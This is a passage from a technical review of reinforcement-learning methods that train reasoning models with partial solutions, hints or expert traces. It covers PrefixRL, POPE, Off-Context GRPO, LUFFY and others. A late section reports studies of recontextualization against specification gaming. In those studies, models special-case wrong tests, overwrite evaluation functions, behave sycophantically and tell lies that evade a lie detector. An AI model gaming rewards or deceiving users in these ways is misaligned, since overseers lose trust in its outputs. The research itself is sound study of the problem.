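$$J^{\star}-J(\bar\pi_T)\ \le\ O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T\,|\mathcal F|}{\delta}}\right)$$

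π₀ is the starting model, μ is the policy that writes the stored solutions, and π̄_T is a mixture of the policies from all T updates. F is the set of functions the algorithm can use to estimate future reward, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term shrinks with more updates, and it is larger if the starting model finds the stored solutions improbable. The second shrinks with more completions per update. No term depends on the chance of stumbling on a first success, because the stored solutions already contain one. The bound covers an idealised algorithm that learns to estimate reward and starts from points all along the solutions. The experiments use a simpler update and a few fixed cuts.

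Setlur and colleagues add that if collecting a correct solution takes at most R attempts, the divergence KL(μ‖π₀) grows only as log R, which is about 9 for 10,000 attempts. This holds if μ is the full distribution of the starting model's correct solutions, but the theorem assumes that μ writes one stored solution with certainty. The divergence is then the negative log-probability of the entire solution, which is about 1,100 for a 5,000-token solution if the starting model typically gives each token a probability of 0.8. The bound still holds, but it is much weaker than it would be if the divergence were log R.

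The paper also proves that in the worst case, ordinary reinforcement learning needs exponentially more attempts than PrefixRL. A combination lock illustrates why. A lock with 40 two-position dials has about a trillion combinations, so a million random guesses will almost certainly fail. If someone sets the first 39 dials correctly, the learner needs only a guess or two to find the last setting. It can then learn the 39th dial, already knowing how to finish from there, and work back to the first. The number of guesses therefore grows in proportion to the number of dials rather than exponentially. Real problems are less extreme than this, because a model can often carry over skills from other problems.

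In 2018 Salimans and Chen trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge by working backwards from a single demonstration. In 2024 Xi and colleagues applied the idea to language models as reverse-curriculum training, which gradually moves the starting point from near the end of a worked solution back to the question. PrefixRL trains on all its cut points at once instead of moving through them in order.

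### Speed and accuracy

Setlur and colleagues trained on 1,000 competition problems that Llama-3.1-8B, which they had first fine-tuned to write long reasoning, had failed in all 512 attempts. The strongest rival method was supervised fine-tuning on the stored solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, so it had access to the same information. All accuracies below are for problems without a prefix.

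PrefixRL matched the other method's accuracy on the training problems with half the computation, even including the computation used to collect the solutions. With equal computation, its final accuracy was 45 percentage points higher, more than three times that of the other method. On Qwen3-4B, the difference was 30 points. A model might partly memorise the answers to problems it trains on, so the held-out tests are more informative. On AIME 2025, the Llama model's single-attempt accuracy was 12 points higher than with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The paper also reports a rise from 38.2% to 61.3% on this test without naming the baseline. That difference is nearly twice as large, so the comparison is presumably with a weaker method.

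The openings can come from a model other than the one being trained. Llama improved about as much with openings from Qwen3-4B as with its own, and the Qwen solutions took less computation to collect. Llama's openings also worked for Qwen.

The training records show why using the stored solutions as direct targets went badly. Importance-weighted off-policy learning trains on the solutions and weights each token by its clipped importance ratio. Some weights were as small as 0.001, which shrank the useful gradient, and the gradients later spiked and the training reward collapsed. Supervised training avoided the spikes but left little variety in the model's answers, so later reinforcement learning had few new solutions to discover. PrefixRL had a larger average gradient and lower gradient variance than either importance-weighted off-policy learning or ordinary reinforcement learning. The variance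 was lower partly because three-quarters of the problems start partway through a solution, so the model samples less than half as many tokens per batch, and shorter samples add less noise.

### Why practice at finishing improves the start

Setlur and colleagues call it back-generalization when a model trained only on prefixed problems improves on plain ones. To measure it, they removed the plain problems from training and tested the model with prefixes of every length, including none. When training included fairly short prefixes, accuracy rose first near the trained lengths, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix. When training used only very long prefixes, the improvement spread more slowly, but it was visible on plain problems after 800 steps.

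The openings received no gradient and training included no plain problems, so the improvement on plain problems must come from parameters that the two tasks share. One explanation, called stitching, is that the model learns to finish from a good intermediate position and then only has to reach that position by itself. Setlur and colleagues argue that stitching is not the full explanation, because a model can abandon the strategy in the opening and learn another.

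The evidence comes from training on openings of a single solution to a hard problem. More than half of these openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first so did close to 90% of the model's completions. That share fell steadily during training, while mentions of a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of completions, became more common. The same shift appeared when the model answered the problem without an opening. The shift is hard to explain if the model merely imitates the opening. However, the evidence is from a single case, and the keyword search does not distinguish using a theorem from only mentioning it.

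In another test, the model trained on one hard problem with a related problem and its full solution in the prompt, instead of a partial solution. It then solved the trained problem within four attempts 63% of the time, compared with 18% after ordinary reinforcement learning on that problem alone. It also solved the related problem 60% of the time when given that problem alone, although it never had to solve it during training. The benefit disappeared when the problem in the prompt was unrelated. The test involved only three problems, but it suggests that training can improve how a model handles text that it reads but never has to write.

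### Openings from experts

*BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example in which stitching alone explains why partial solutions help. A student starts at position 0 on a line and must reach position K, but it can only step left or right at random, which takes about K² steps. The expert reaches K by jumping several positions at a time. The student cannot make these jumps, so imitating the expert teaches it nothing, but it can start from the places where the expert landed. If the expert makes T equal jumps, each gap is K/T wide and takes the student about (K/T)² steps to cross. The student learns to cross the last gap first, stores the path and works backwards. The complete path then has about K²/T steps. With K = 100 and T = 10, that is 1,000 steps instead of 10,000.

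No student policy in this example could write the expert's solution, so the assumption behind PrefixRL's first theorem fails. Training from the expert's positions still works, so the assumption is sufficient but not necessary. It works because the state is only a position, and a student that walks to position 90 is in the same state as when it learned to finish from there. But when a language model reaches an intermediate result in its own words, the preceding text differs from the expert's. Training on the expert's partial solutions then helps only if the model represents the two texts in a similar way.

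BREAD gives the model part of an expert solution only if all eight of its initial attempts at a question fail. If any succeeds, the method does an ordinary GRPO update. Otherwise, it divides the expert solution into ten pieces, attaches the first half to the question and samples eight more attempts. It lengthens the supplied opening if these all fail and shortens it if they all succeed, repeating until some attempts succeed and others fail. The loss covers only the model's continuation.

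On NuminaMath-CoT, a set of competition and textbook problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 64.7% with BREAD, 53.7% with supervised training followed by GRPO, and 47.5% with GRPO alone. BREAD matched the best rival method in a quarter of the training steps. On the easier MATH dataset, it had no advantage over supervised training followed by GRPO (84.3% against 84.6%), which fits the idea that openings help mainly where unaided attempts fail. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that a model trained with 40% of the expert solution present improved on questions without any hint, an effect that Setlur and colleagues later called back-generalization.

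Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, place the opening of a human solution in the prompt and tell the model to study it and continue. For each problem, they try several openings and keep the shortest one that lets the starting model succeed at least once. Training uses equal numbers of problems with and without this guidance. The model never trains on the guidance tokens because they are part of the prompt.

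The POPE experiments used 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. The first two result columns cover these training problems, and the last two cover held-out competitions.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no guidance | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
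| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Imitating the opening plus a correct completion | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
| Imitating the full human solution | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |

In the fourth row, the model is trained to imitate the same openings that POPE uses, and it does worse than with unguided reinforcement learning. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask, because the imitation rows involve no reinforcement learning. However, Qu and colleagues found that imitation followed by reinforcement learning did virtually no better than reinforcement learning alone. The second row also shows that even unguided training eventually found solutions to some of the problems that the model had failed 128 times.

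Guidance helped most when training also included easier problems. With 1,000 easier problems added, single-attempt accuracy on the hard problems was 2.2% without guidance and 14.0% with it. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which updates favour problems that already earn reward and hold back progress on the rest. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was almost identical in the two runs, at 61.9% and 62.0%, so solving more of the hard training problems did not necessarily help on easier tests.

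POPE also provides the most direct test of stitching in a language model. Models trained on long reasoning often restate and recheck earlier steps. Qu and colleagues propose that this brings a guided model to states close to those it could reach from the problem alone. To test this, they instructed the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the guidance. The model then did better with guidance and worse without it, as their explanation predicts. The new instruction may also have changed the model's reasoning in other ways, so the result supports stitching but does not prove it. Both versions kept the guidance out of the loss, yet the model relied on it more under the new instruction, which shows that masking alone does not determine how much a model depends on help.

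### Repairing a solution in the middle

A supplied opening cannot correct a mistake that the model makes later. *InT* found that more than 60% of first errors in failed attempts at hard problems came after the fiftieth step. In its method, the model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a single replacement for it, keeping the steps before it.

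On 334 problems with no success in 128 attempts, continuing from the replacement instead of the original error raised the success rate from 0.07% to 1.56%. With 32 continuations per problem, the number of problems solved at least once rose from 29 to 80. When the model wrote its replacements without a reference solution to compare against, only 47 were solved.

The imitation loss on these repairs, applied before reinforcement learning, covers the correct opening and the replacement step, but not the continuation that follows. An experiment on 235 problems supports this choice:

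| Tokens in the imitation loss | Problems solved at least once | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and replacement | 202 | 7.71% |
| Replacement only | 162 | 2.87% |
| Opening, replacement and continuation | 111 | 2.31% |

The explanation in *InT* is that without training on the opening, the model may start differently and make other mistakes that the replacement doesn't fix. Training on the continuation narrows the range of solutions the model tries. Imitating the opening is also less risky here than in POPE, because the model wrote it without help and already assigns it high probability.

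With repairs, accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose from 11.7% for the starting model to 25.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone reached 23.5%, so most of the gain did not come from the repairs. The test used 40 problems, so the difference between the two results is less than one problem. Across all four held-out tests, the average was 34.9% with repairs and 32.0% without. The paper's own averages, 33.7% and 28.3%, show a larger gap because they include the training problems. Reinforcement learning with hints averaged 29.9% on the same four tests, but it used a hint dataset from another project, so the comparison may be unfair to hints.

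In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) repair a larger model's solutions and fine-tune a smaller model on them, without reinforcement learning. The larger model writes a solution, and a tutor model compares it with a reference. If the solution fails, the tutor cuts it back to the last useful paragraph and inserts a hint in the larger model's style, and the larger model continues from there. Hints range from naming the next goal to carrying out the step the model is stuck on, and they get stronger while the model makes no progress.

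At first the larger model often ignored the hints, either ending its reasoning immediately or writing a word such as "Wait" and returning to its previous approach. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore blocked the end marker and a list of such words for 200 tokens after each hint. The finished training example leaves out the failed passages, and the smaller model trains on the useful opening, the hints and the continuations.

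Training on the repaired solutions gave better results than training on unedited ones from the same larger model. Accuracy on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 was 64.4%, compared with 60.6%, and the average score on olympiad proofs was 1.15 out of 7, compared with 0.97. The smaller model also began to write its own hint-like passages, which appeared in 30.5% of its proof attempts and 22.2% of its AIME attempts, but never in models trained without hints. Hints made up only about 4% of the training tokens but accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the loss at the start of training. This is expected with an imitation loss on inserted text, because the smaller model assigned the hints very low probability.

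It is unclear whether these passages help. Mahdavi and colleagues did not try masking the hints, and attempts with such passages scored only 0.16 points higher than other attempts at the same problem. Too much hinting appears to do harm. Removing 219 examples in which the strongest hints had brought no progress raised the number of proof attempts that ended without intervention, out of 1,440, from 820 to 927.

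*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also uses supplied openings but does not mask them. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, the method samples eight more from openings of various lengths, including zero. Correct results replace some of the failures in the group, and if no attempt is correct, the method inserts the reference solution. The update treats each inserted solution as an answer to the plain problem and trains on every token. Because only correct solutions are inserted, the update makes the model more likely to write their openings.

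How natural the whole solution is for the model matters more without a mask. Wang and colleagues measure this as the distance between the inserted solutions and the correct solutions that the model would write unaided. They prove that, up to a small bounded term, this distance falls as the product dS rises. Here d is the probability that the model finishes correctly in a way that differs from the reference, and S is the negative log-probability of the part of the reference that the model replaces. Suppose a short opening gives d = 0.25 and S = 400, while a longer one gives d = 0.45 and S = 200. The products are 100 and 90, so the short opening is preferable even though it succeeds less often.

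In Wang and colleagues' comparison, training on the opening did about as well as masking it. They measured the share of 150 competition questions that a model solved at least once in 12 attempts. On Qwen3-4B, their method scored 67.3%, BREAD 66.7% and GRPO 64.0%, so their method beat BREAD by one question. On Qwen3-8B, the scores were 70.0%, 67.3% and 62.7%, a lead of four questions over BREAD. The two methods also choose openings differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking. In another run on Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues inserted only the reference solution into failed groups, without completions by the model. The score fell to 56.7%, well below the 64.0% for GRPO without help.

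## Generating with a hint and updating without it

A hint can be present while the model writes a rollout and absent when the training code computes the update. The hint helps the model find solutions, and the update changes their probability under the plain prompt, which the model will see in use. Agrawal and colleagues call such rollouts off-context. Because the hint influenced which solutions the model wrote, the rollouts are a biased sample of what it would write alone, and the update has to account for that.

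### Three ratios for the same token

Let x be the plain problem and g(x) the problem with a hint, such as "Factor 720 into primes first." Suppose that with this hint the policy opens with a factorisation 80% of the time. Without it, the policy usually starts listing divisors and factorises only 10% of the time. Treating that opening as a single token, its importance ratio can take three forms:

$$\rho^{\text{guided}}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid g(x),y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid g(x),y_{<t})},\qquad \rho^{\text{uncorrected}}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad \rho^{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid g(x),y_{<t})}$$

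| Ratio | Where the hint appears | Value at the first update | What the update optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | Numerator and denominator | 0.8/0.8 = 1 | Success with the hint present |
| Uncorrected | Neither | 0.1/0.1 = 1 | Neither objective; it moves the plain-prompt policy towards successful hinted rollouts |
| Corrected | Denominator only | 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 | Success without the hint |

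The guided ratio amounts to ordinary GRPO on an easier question. PrefixRL, POPE and BREAD all use it on their prefixed problems.

The uncorrected ratio treats the hinted rollouts as if the model had written them from the plain prompt. The factorisation then appears in the data eight times as often as it should, and the update does not correct for this. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, the gradients grew early in training and the reward later collapsed. Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) had already found the same ratio unstable in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*.

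The corrected ratio has the true behaviour policy in the denominator. Agrawal and colleagues describe their method, Off-Context GRPO, as the only one that combines hinted rollouts with this correction, but Nath and colleagues had used the same ratio a year earlier.

Masking the hint in the loss can't replace the correction, because the later tokens still depend on the hint and the update uses the guided ratio. The runs that collapsed did mask the hint. If the code also deletes the hint from the context, both the numerator and the denominator change, which gives the uncorrected ratio.

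A rollout must also make sense once the hint is removed. Agrawal and colleagues put a partial reference solution in the prompt and want a full answer. In the system prompt, they instruct the model to write its own solution without repeating the reference text, but in the problem prompt they instruct it to "Complete the rest of the solution". A model that follows the second instruction literally will start in the middle, and a successful rollout of this kind trains it to skip the beginning of the argument.

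### How the correction weights successes and failures

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p = 0.05 without the hint and q = 0.5 with it. Out of 100 hinted rollouts, about 50 succeed and 50 fail. Without the hint, about 5 would succeed and 95 would fail. For the hinted rollouts to stand in for unhinted ones, the 50 successes must count as 5 and the 50 failures as 95. The average weights are therefore 0.1 and 1.9, or in general

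$$\lambda_+=\frac{p}{q},\qquad \lambda_-=\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Individual weights vary around these averages. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of proving that |a·b| ≤ ‖a‖‖b‖. They argue that the weight stays close to 1 if the hint is only "consider ‖a−b‖² ≥ 0" and the model works out the rest, but is far below 1 if the hint contains the whole proof and the model copies it.

The correction is less selective than this example suggests. If a hint raises the success rate from 5% to 50%, the successful hinted rollouts have an average weight of 0.1. The weight measures how much the hint changed the probability of an answer, not how much of the reasoning the model did itself, so successes that follow a short hint can be discounted as heavily as those that follow a long partial solution.

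The exact correction also cannot create a learning signal that the unguided objective lacks. The paper's analysis uses the advantage r − q, where r is the score. Write s̄₊ for the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the correct answers the model would give without the hint, and s̄₋ for the average over the incorrect ones. The expected gradient is then

$$p(1-q)\,\bar s_+-(1-p)\,q\,\bar s_-=p\,\bar s_+$$

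The two sides are equal because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1, which makes p s̄₊ + (1 − p) s̄₋ zero. The right-hand side is the gradient of the unguided success rate, which does not depend on q. If p is close to zero, so is the expected gradient, however good the hint. Agrawal and colleagues point out that failures still produce an update when p is near zero, but on average that part of the update is also proportional to p. The hint helps by making the estimate of this gradient less noisy. At p = 0.05, half of the rollouts are successes with small weights, instead of one in twenty with full weight. Nath and colleagues prove a similar limit, in which the gain from hinted rollouts goes to zero as the unguided success rate does.

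Off-Context GRPO still improves on problems that the starting model failed 64 times, probably because the experiments don't use the exact correction. The exact correction weights a whole answer by the product of its token ratios. The experiments weight each token by its own ratio, which doesn't account for how rarely the model would have reached that point without the hint. For example, when counting the divisors of 720, the step "add one to each exponent" can get nearly full credit once the factorisation is written, even if the model would rarely have found the factorisation itself. This makes learning possible on very hard problems, but the update is no longer an unbiased estimate of the unguided gradient.

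The experiments also clip the ratios at 0.8 and 1.2, which introduces the same bias as it does for a forced "Wait". The opening factorisation starts with a ratio of 0.125, so clipping removes its gradient in failed rollouts but not in successful ones. The update can therefore raise the probability of tokens that the hint made much more likely but cannot lower it, which works against the purpose of the correction.

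### Why long hints make the correction noisy

Agrawal and colleagues bound the noise by assuming that each hint token changes the log-probability of the model's next token by at most η. For a hint of n tokens, the part of the ratio due to the hint, γ, then satisfies

$$e^{-n\eta}\le\gamma\le e^{n\eta},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\gamma)\le e^{2n\eta}-1$$

With η = 0.02, the variance is at most 1.2 for a 20-token hint and at most 54 for a 100-token hint. The paper concludes that developers should use the shortest hint that produces a success. This advice is sensible, but it is doubtful that η is small for the tokens that matter most. A single token giving the correct exponent could raise the model's probability for the next step from 0.3 to 0.99, increasing the log probability by 1.2.

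The bound does not depend on rollout length only because it concerns the ratio of a single token. The paper presents this independence as an advantage, but its proof that the correction is unbiased uses the product of all the ratios in the answer, whose variance can grow with every token. The paper therefore proves low bias for one estimator and bounded variance for another, and no version of the method has both guarantees.

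### The comparison on hard problems

For the main experiment, Agrawal and colleagues selected 595 problems from MATH that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. They tried showing the model the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then 100% of the reference solution, and kept the shortest portion that led to at least one success in eight attempts. The training set contained each problem with and without this help. Another version of the method chose the length again during training. Both versions trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the frozen original model.

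The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded. The held-out score is the average across three sets of mathematics problems: AIME questions from 1983 to 2026, Gaokao2023 and OmniMath. The smaller models had their own sets of hard training problems.

| Method | Held-out, 7B | Held-out, 3B | Held-out, 1.5B | Hard training problems, 7B | Hard training problems, 3B | Hard training problems, 1.5B |
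|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.8 | 22.0 | 17.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| POPE | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| BREAD | 29.5 | 22.7 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Off-Context GRPO, fixed length | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Off-Context GRPO, adaptive length | 30.8 | 24.4 | 18.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

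At 7B, all the guided methods beat GRPO on held-out problems, and the corrected method with fixed hints did best. At 3B and 1.5B, PrefixRL and BREAD fell below GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues take this as evidence that small models cannot handle the mismatch between training with guidance and solving problems without it. But POPE, which also optimises the guided objective, stayed slightly above GRPO at both sizes.

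The small-model results come from one training run per method, and some of the reversals are tiny. PrefixRL at 3B and BREAD at 1.5B each trailed GRPO by only 0.1 points. The 7B results average three runs. About two-thirds of the corrected method's lead over POPE comes from Gaokao2023, where it scored 51.6% and POPE scored 48.9%, and both scores had standard deviations of more than two points. When the models had 16 attempts per problem, the two methods tied at 51.4%.

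The baselines are also reimplementations. They share one training set and one set of hyperparameters, which helps isolate the effect of the algorithm but means PrefixRL was not run in its usual setup. It had one prefix of a human reference solution per problem, instead of several prefixes of a solution written by the model itself.

The scores on the training problems are harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation. The correction is supposed to optimise unaided success on these problems, but at 3B the corrected method scored only 1.3% on them, barely above GRPO, while POPE scored 6.1%. POPE also led at the other two sizes, by smaller margins. The corrected method's advantage is therefore in transfer to new problems, possibly because discounting hint-dependent successes prevents the model from memorising particular solutions, but the experiments don't test this.

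In a separate comparison at 7B, the method used written hints instead of partial solutions. Averaged over the same three sets, fixed hints scored 28.4%, about the same as GRPO's 28.5%, while adaptive hints scored 30.3%. The theory applies to any kind of help, but the fixed version lost its advantage when written hints replaced partial solutions.

### When the guided objective goes wrong

Agrawal and colleagues also give a small example in which the guided objective selects a useless policy. The model takes a shortcut with probability θ and otherwise reasons properly. The shortcut, which could be copying a number from the hint, always succeeds with the hint and never without it. Proper reasoning succeeds with probability β in both cases. The two objectives are

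$$J(\theta)=(1-\theta)\,\beta,\qquad J^{\text{guide}}(\theta)=\theta+(1-\theta)\,\beta$$

The guided objective is highest at θ = 1, where the model always takes the shortcut and never succeeds by itself. The unguided objective is highest at θ = 0.

The consistency theorem of Setlur and colleagues does not rule this out, because it assumes that some available policy solves every plain problem with certainty. In the shortcut example, no policy succeeds without a hint with probability greater than β, which is below 1.

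PrefixRL also trains on plain problems, which the example leaves out. With one plain and one hinted copy of the problem, the combined objective is J + J^guide, which equals 2β if the model always reasons properly and 1 if it always takes the shortcut. Proper reasoning scores higher when β is above 0.5. With three hinted copies for each plain one, as in PrefixRL's experiments, β would have to exceed 0.75. Plain problems protect against the shortcut only if the model is already fairly good at solving them without hints, and these methods target problems where it is not.

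The example also assumes that a single θ controls the model's behaviour with and without the hint, whereas a real model could learn to copy when given a hint and reason properly otherwise. The guided objective would then not harm performance on problems without hints, but it might not improve it either. Back-generalization also depends on training with the hint affecting what the model does without it, and this effect can transfer either a useful strategy or a useless shortcut.

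So the disagreement is largely about whether the model being trained could learn to solve the problems unaided. This is more plausible when the stored solutions are the model's own, as in most of Setlur and colleagues' experiments, than when a 1.5B model gets the openings of human solutions to problems it has never solved. The poor results of PrefixRL and BREAD on small models fit this explanation, though they come from single runs.

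*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compares plain GRPO with GRPO that gives the model a hint, either pseudocode or the name of the key algorithmic idea. Each run stopped once the model succeeded on about 60% of the training problems, which took 170 steps without hints, 70 with pseudocode and 60 with the key idea. The models did about equally well on problems close to the training set, but both hinted models did worse than the unhinted one on the most distant problems. Because the hinted models trained for less than half as many steps, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hints from that of shorter training.

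Xia and colleagues try to avoid the problem by choosing better hints. They measure how strongly a correct rollout depends on its hint. They favor hints that produce a group with both correct and incorrect rollouts, and whose correct rollouts the model should still be able to produce without the hint.

### Guide-GRPO and the trouble with clipping

Nath and colleagues' Guide-GRPO gives hints only when every plain rollout fails. GPT-4o writes the hints from a reference solution and is instructed to avoid calculations that would bypass the trained model's own reasoning. The plain and hinted rollouts then form one group. If eight plain rollouts fail and four of eight hinted ones succeed, the average score is 0.25, so the plain failures receive negative advantages too.

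In addition to the uncorrected ratio, Nath and colleagues tested the corrected ratio with clipping, and training diverged after about 50 steps. They attribute this to clipping, which artificially raises the small ratios of hinted rollouts and so makes updates unstable. The GRPO formula supports only part of this explanation, because a ratio raised by clipping is a constant and has no gradient. The instability may instead come from the one-sided bias that also affects Off-Context GRPO.

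Without clipping, training was stable. Off-Context GRPO uses clipping and apparently does not diverge, so clipping does not cause instability in every setup. The two methods differ in their hints, how they form groups and whether they train the whole model.

Guide-GRPO also adjusts the corrected ratios. For a token with ratio w, it uses the factor

$$f(w)=\frac{1}{P_{90}+w}$$

where P₉₀ is the 90th percentile of the ratios in that rollout. If P₉₀ is 1, the factor is 0.91 for a token with a ratio of 0.1 and 0.5 for a token with a ratio of 1. It favours the tokens that the model would have been unlikely to write without the hint, which are the ones the correction discounts. Nath and colleagues report small gains from this in preliminary tests. It also means that the final update doesn't strictly follow the unguided objective.

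On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Guide-GRPO averaged 51.0% across seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for GRPO. With 16 attempts per problem, the scores rose to 70.2% and 67.1%. Allowing longer answers cut the 7B model's single-attempt lead to 0.3 points, while a 32B model gained 3.4 points. The paper's confidence intervals cover repeated evaluation but not repeated training, so a lead of a fraction of a point could come from variation between training runs.

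The effect of giving hints all the time was much larger. A model that always received them during training averaged only 41.0%, close to the starting model's 38.4% and far below ordinary GRPO. Giving hints when fewer than a quarter of plain attempts succeeded did almost as well as giving them only when every plain attempt failed (50.5%). If the correction made hinted rollouts a full substitute for plain ones, constant hints should not have lowered the average by ten points. Nath and colleagues also offer a proof that selective hints are better than constant ones, but it contains a sign error. It derives a difference that is zero or negative and concludes that the difference is zero or positive.

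*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent that answers questions about images and can write Python code to crop, enhance or measure them. If eight attempts at a problem fail, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solves it with code and, if its answer is correct, turns the solution into a hint that omits the answer. The agent then makes eight more attempts with the hint. The update computes the numerator of the ratio without the hint and the denominator with it. The outputs of the agent's code stay in the context throughout because the agent's own actions produced them, but they receive no gradient.

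In Beacon, adding hints to GRPO raised average accuracy across 13 benchmarks from 57.1% to 57.6%. Adding them to a version that also rewarded the agent for avoiding unnecessary code raised it from 57.8% to 59.0%. Beacon clips at the standard limits and reports no divergence. It does not compare different ratios, so the results show that hints helped this agent but not that the correction was necessary.

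### Swapping the prompt to discourage misbehaviour

Recontextualization, which *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) credits to Azarbal and colleagues, also generates rollouts under one prompt and updates the model under another. Its purpose is to keep a flawed reward from teaching bad behaviour. The model answers under a prompt that discourages the behaviour, such as "be honest to the user", and the update treats the answer as a response to a prompt that permits or even requests lying. Honest answers then teach the model to be honest even when the prompt allows lying. If the reward favours a dishonest answer, the model learns to lie under a prompt that permits it.

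*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that the method prevented models from learning four kinds of misbehaviour: meeting evaluation criteria at the expense of answer quality, writing code that special-cases incorrect tests, overwriting the evaluation function, and sycophancy. In the test-case experiment, each programming problem came with three visible tests, the first always wrong. The reward counted the tests passed, so a solution that special-cased the wrong test scored higher than a correct one. This experiment fine-tuned the model on its highest-scoring answers, so it used no importance ratios.

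Ratios did affect an early experiment with GRPO, in which the reward favoured lies that a lie detector had missed. Recontextualization reduced deception and gave a higher true reward than standard training when the detector caught 70% of lies, but standard training did better when it caught 95%. The developers later found that many ratios had fallen outside the clipping range, so many answers contributed nothing to the update. Swapping prompts at random had a comparable effect, as did imposing similarly skewed ratios on standard training, which indicates that much of the benefit came from weaker updates rather than from the meaning of the prompts.

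They now recommend computing both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio under the training prompt. This is the uncorrected ratio that proved unstable with mathematical hints. It suits this case because the aim is to transfer behaviour from one prompt to another, and a correction would give less weight to the answers that the first prompt made more likely. A short instruction to be honest may also change the model's answers less than a partial solution does, which would leave a smaller mismatch.

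The mismatch can still teach a model that it need not follow instructions. In the lie-detector experiment, the training prompt told the model to lie every time, but only about 25% of its answers were deceptive at the start. In the sycophancy experiment, recontextualized models did about 2% worse than standard ones on a test of following precise instructions.

Another objection is that the original prompt still influences the model's reasoning after the prompt is swapped. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* demonstrates this with the opposite swap. The model wrote code under a prompt that encouraged it to exploit the tests, then trained on the answers without that prompt. Exploitation increased even though the training data included only answers that did not exploit the tests. About half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, 32% said the model intended to pass the tests,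 and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In ordinary recontextualization, this influence can help, because training on reasoning written under an instruction to behave well may make the model more inclined to behave well in other contexts. But if the model cheats despite the instruction, its reasoning may include a decision to break a rule it has recognised, and a flawed reward would reinforce that decision along with the cheating.

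Mathematical hints can leave similar traces. A successful rollout might contain the phrase "as the hint suggests", and updating on it without the hint makes the model more likely to refer to a hint that does not exist. The uncorrected ratio gives the start of such a phrase full weight, while the corrected ratio gives it very little, because the model would almost never write it from the plain prompt.

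## Adding complete expert solutions to a GRPO group

A training procedure can add a complete expert solution to the group instead of guiding the model's own rollouts. LUFFY, a method from Yan and colleagues (April 2025), does this with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The model then trains on how to start a solution as well as how to finish one.

### The expert's unknown probabilities

The importance ratio of an expert token should be the policy's probability divided by DeepSeek-R1's. Developers rarely know DeepSeek-R1's probability, because public datasets usually contain only the text of expert solutions, and recomputing the probabilities would mean running a very large model over all of them. The expert may also split text into tokens differently from the policy. Yan and colleagues therefore set the expert's probability to 1 for every token, which makes the ratio equal to the policy's probability.

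LUFFY treats DeepSeek-R1's probability for each token as 1, which would be correct only if DeepSeek-R1 always wrote the same solution. If DeepSeek-R1 gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.2, the true ratio is 0.5, but LUFFY uses 0.2. The error is largest for tokens to which DeepSeek-R1 gave the lowest probability.

Setting the denominator to 1 also changes which policy maximises the objective. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 starts divisor problems by factoring 60% of the time and by listing small divisors 40% of the time, and both starts earn the same advantage. With the true ratio, the update favours neither start. With a denominator of 1, the average objective is proportional to 0.6π₁ + 0.4π₂, where π₁ and π₂ are the policy's probabilities of factoring and listing. This is highest when the policy always factors, so the update favours the expert's more common start and removes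 the other. Ordinary imitation would reproduce the 60–40 split.

### Why unfamiliar steps barely register

With the denominator set to 1, an expert token's gradient weight is its advantage times the policy's probability for it. At equal advantage, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets ninety times the weight of one at 0.01. The update therefore mostly reinforces tokens the model was already likely to produce and has little effect on the unlikely ones it most needs to learn. Yan and colleagues found that the model's outputs lost diversity much faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

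Their remedy, policy shaping, replaces the ratio x with a function of it:

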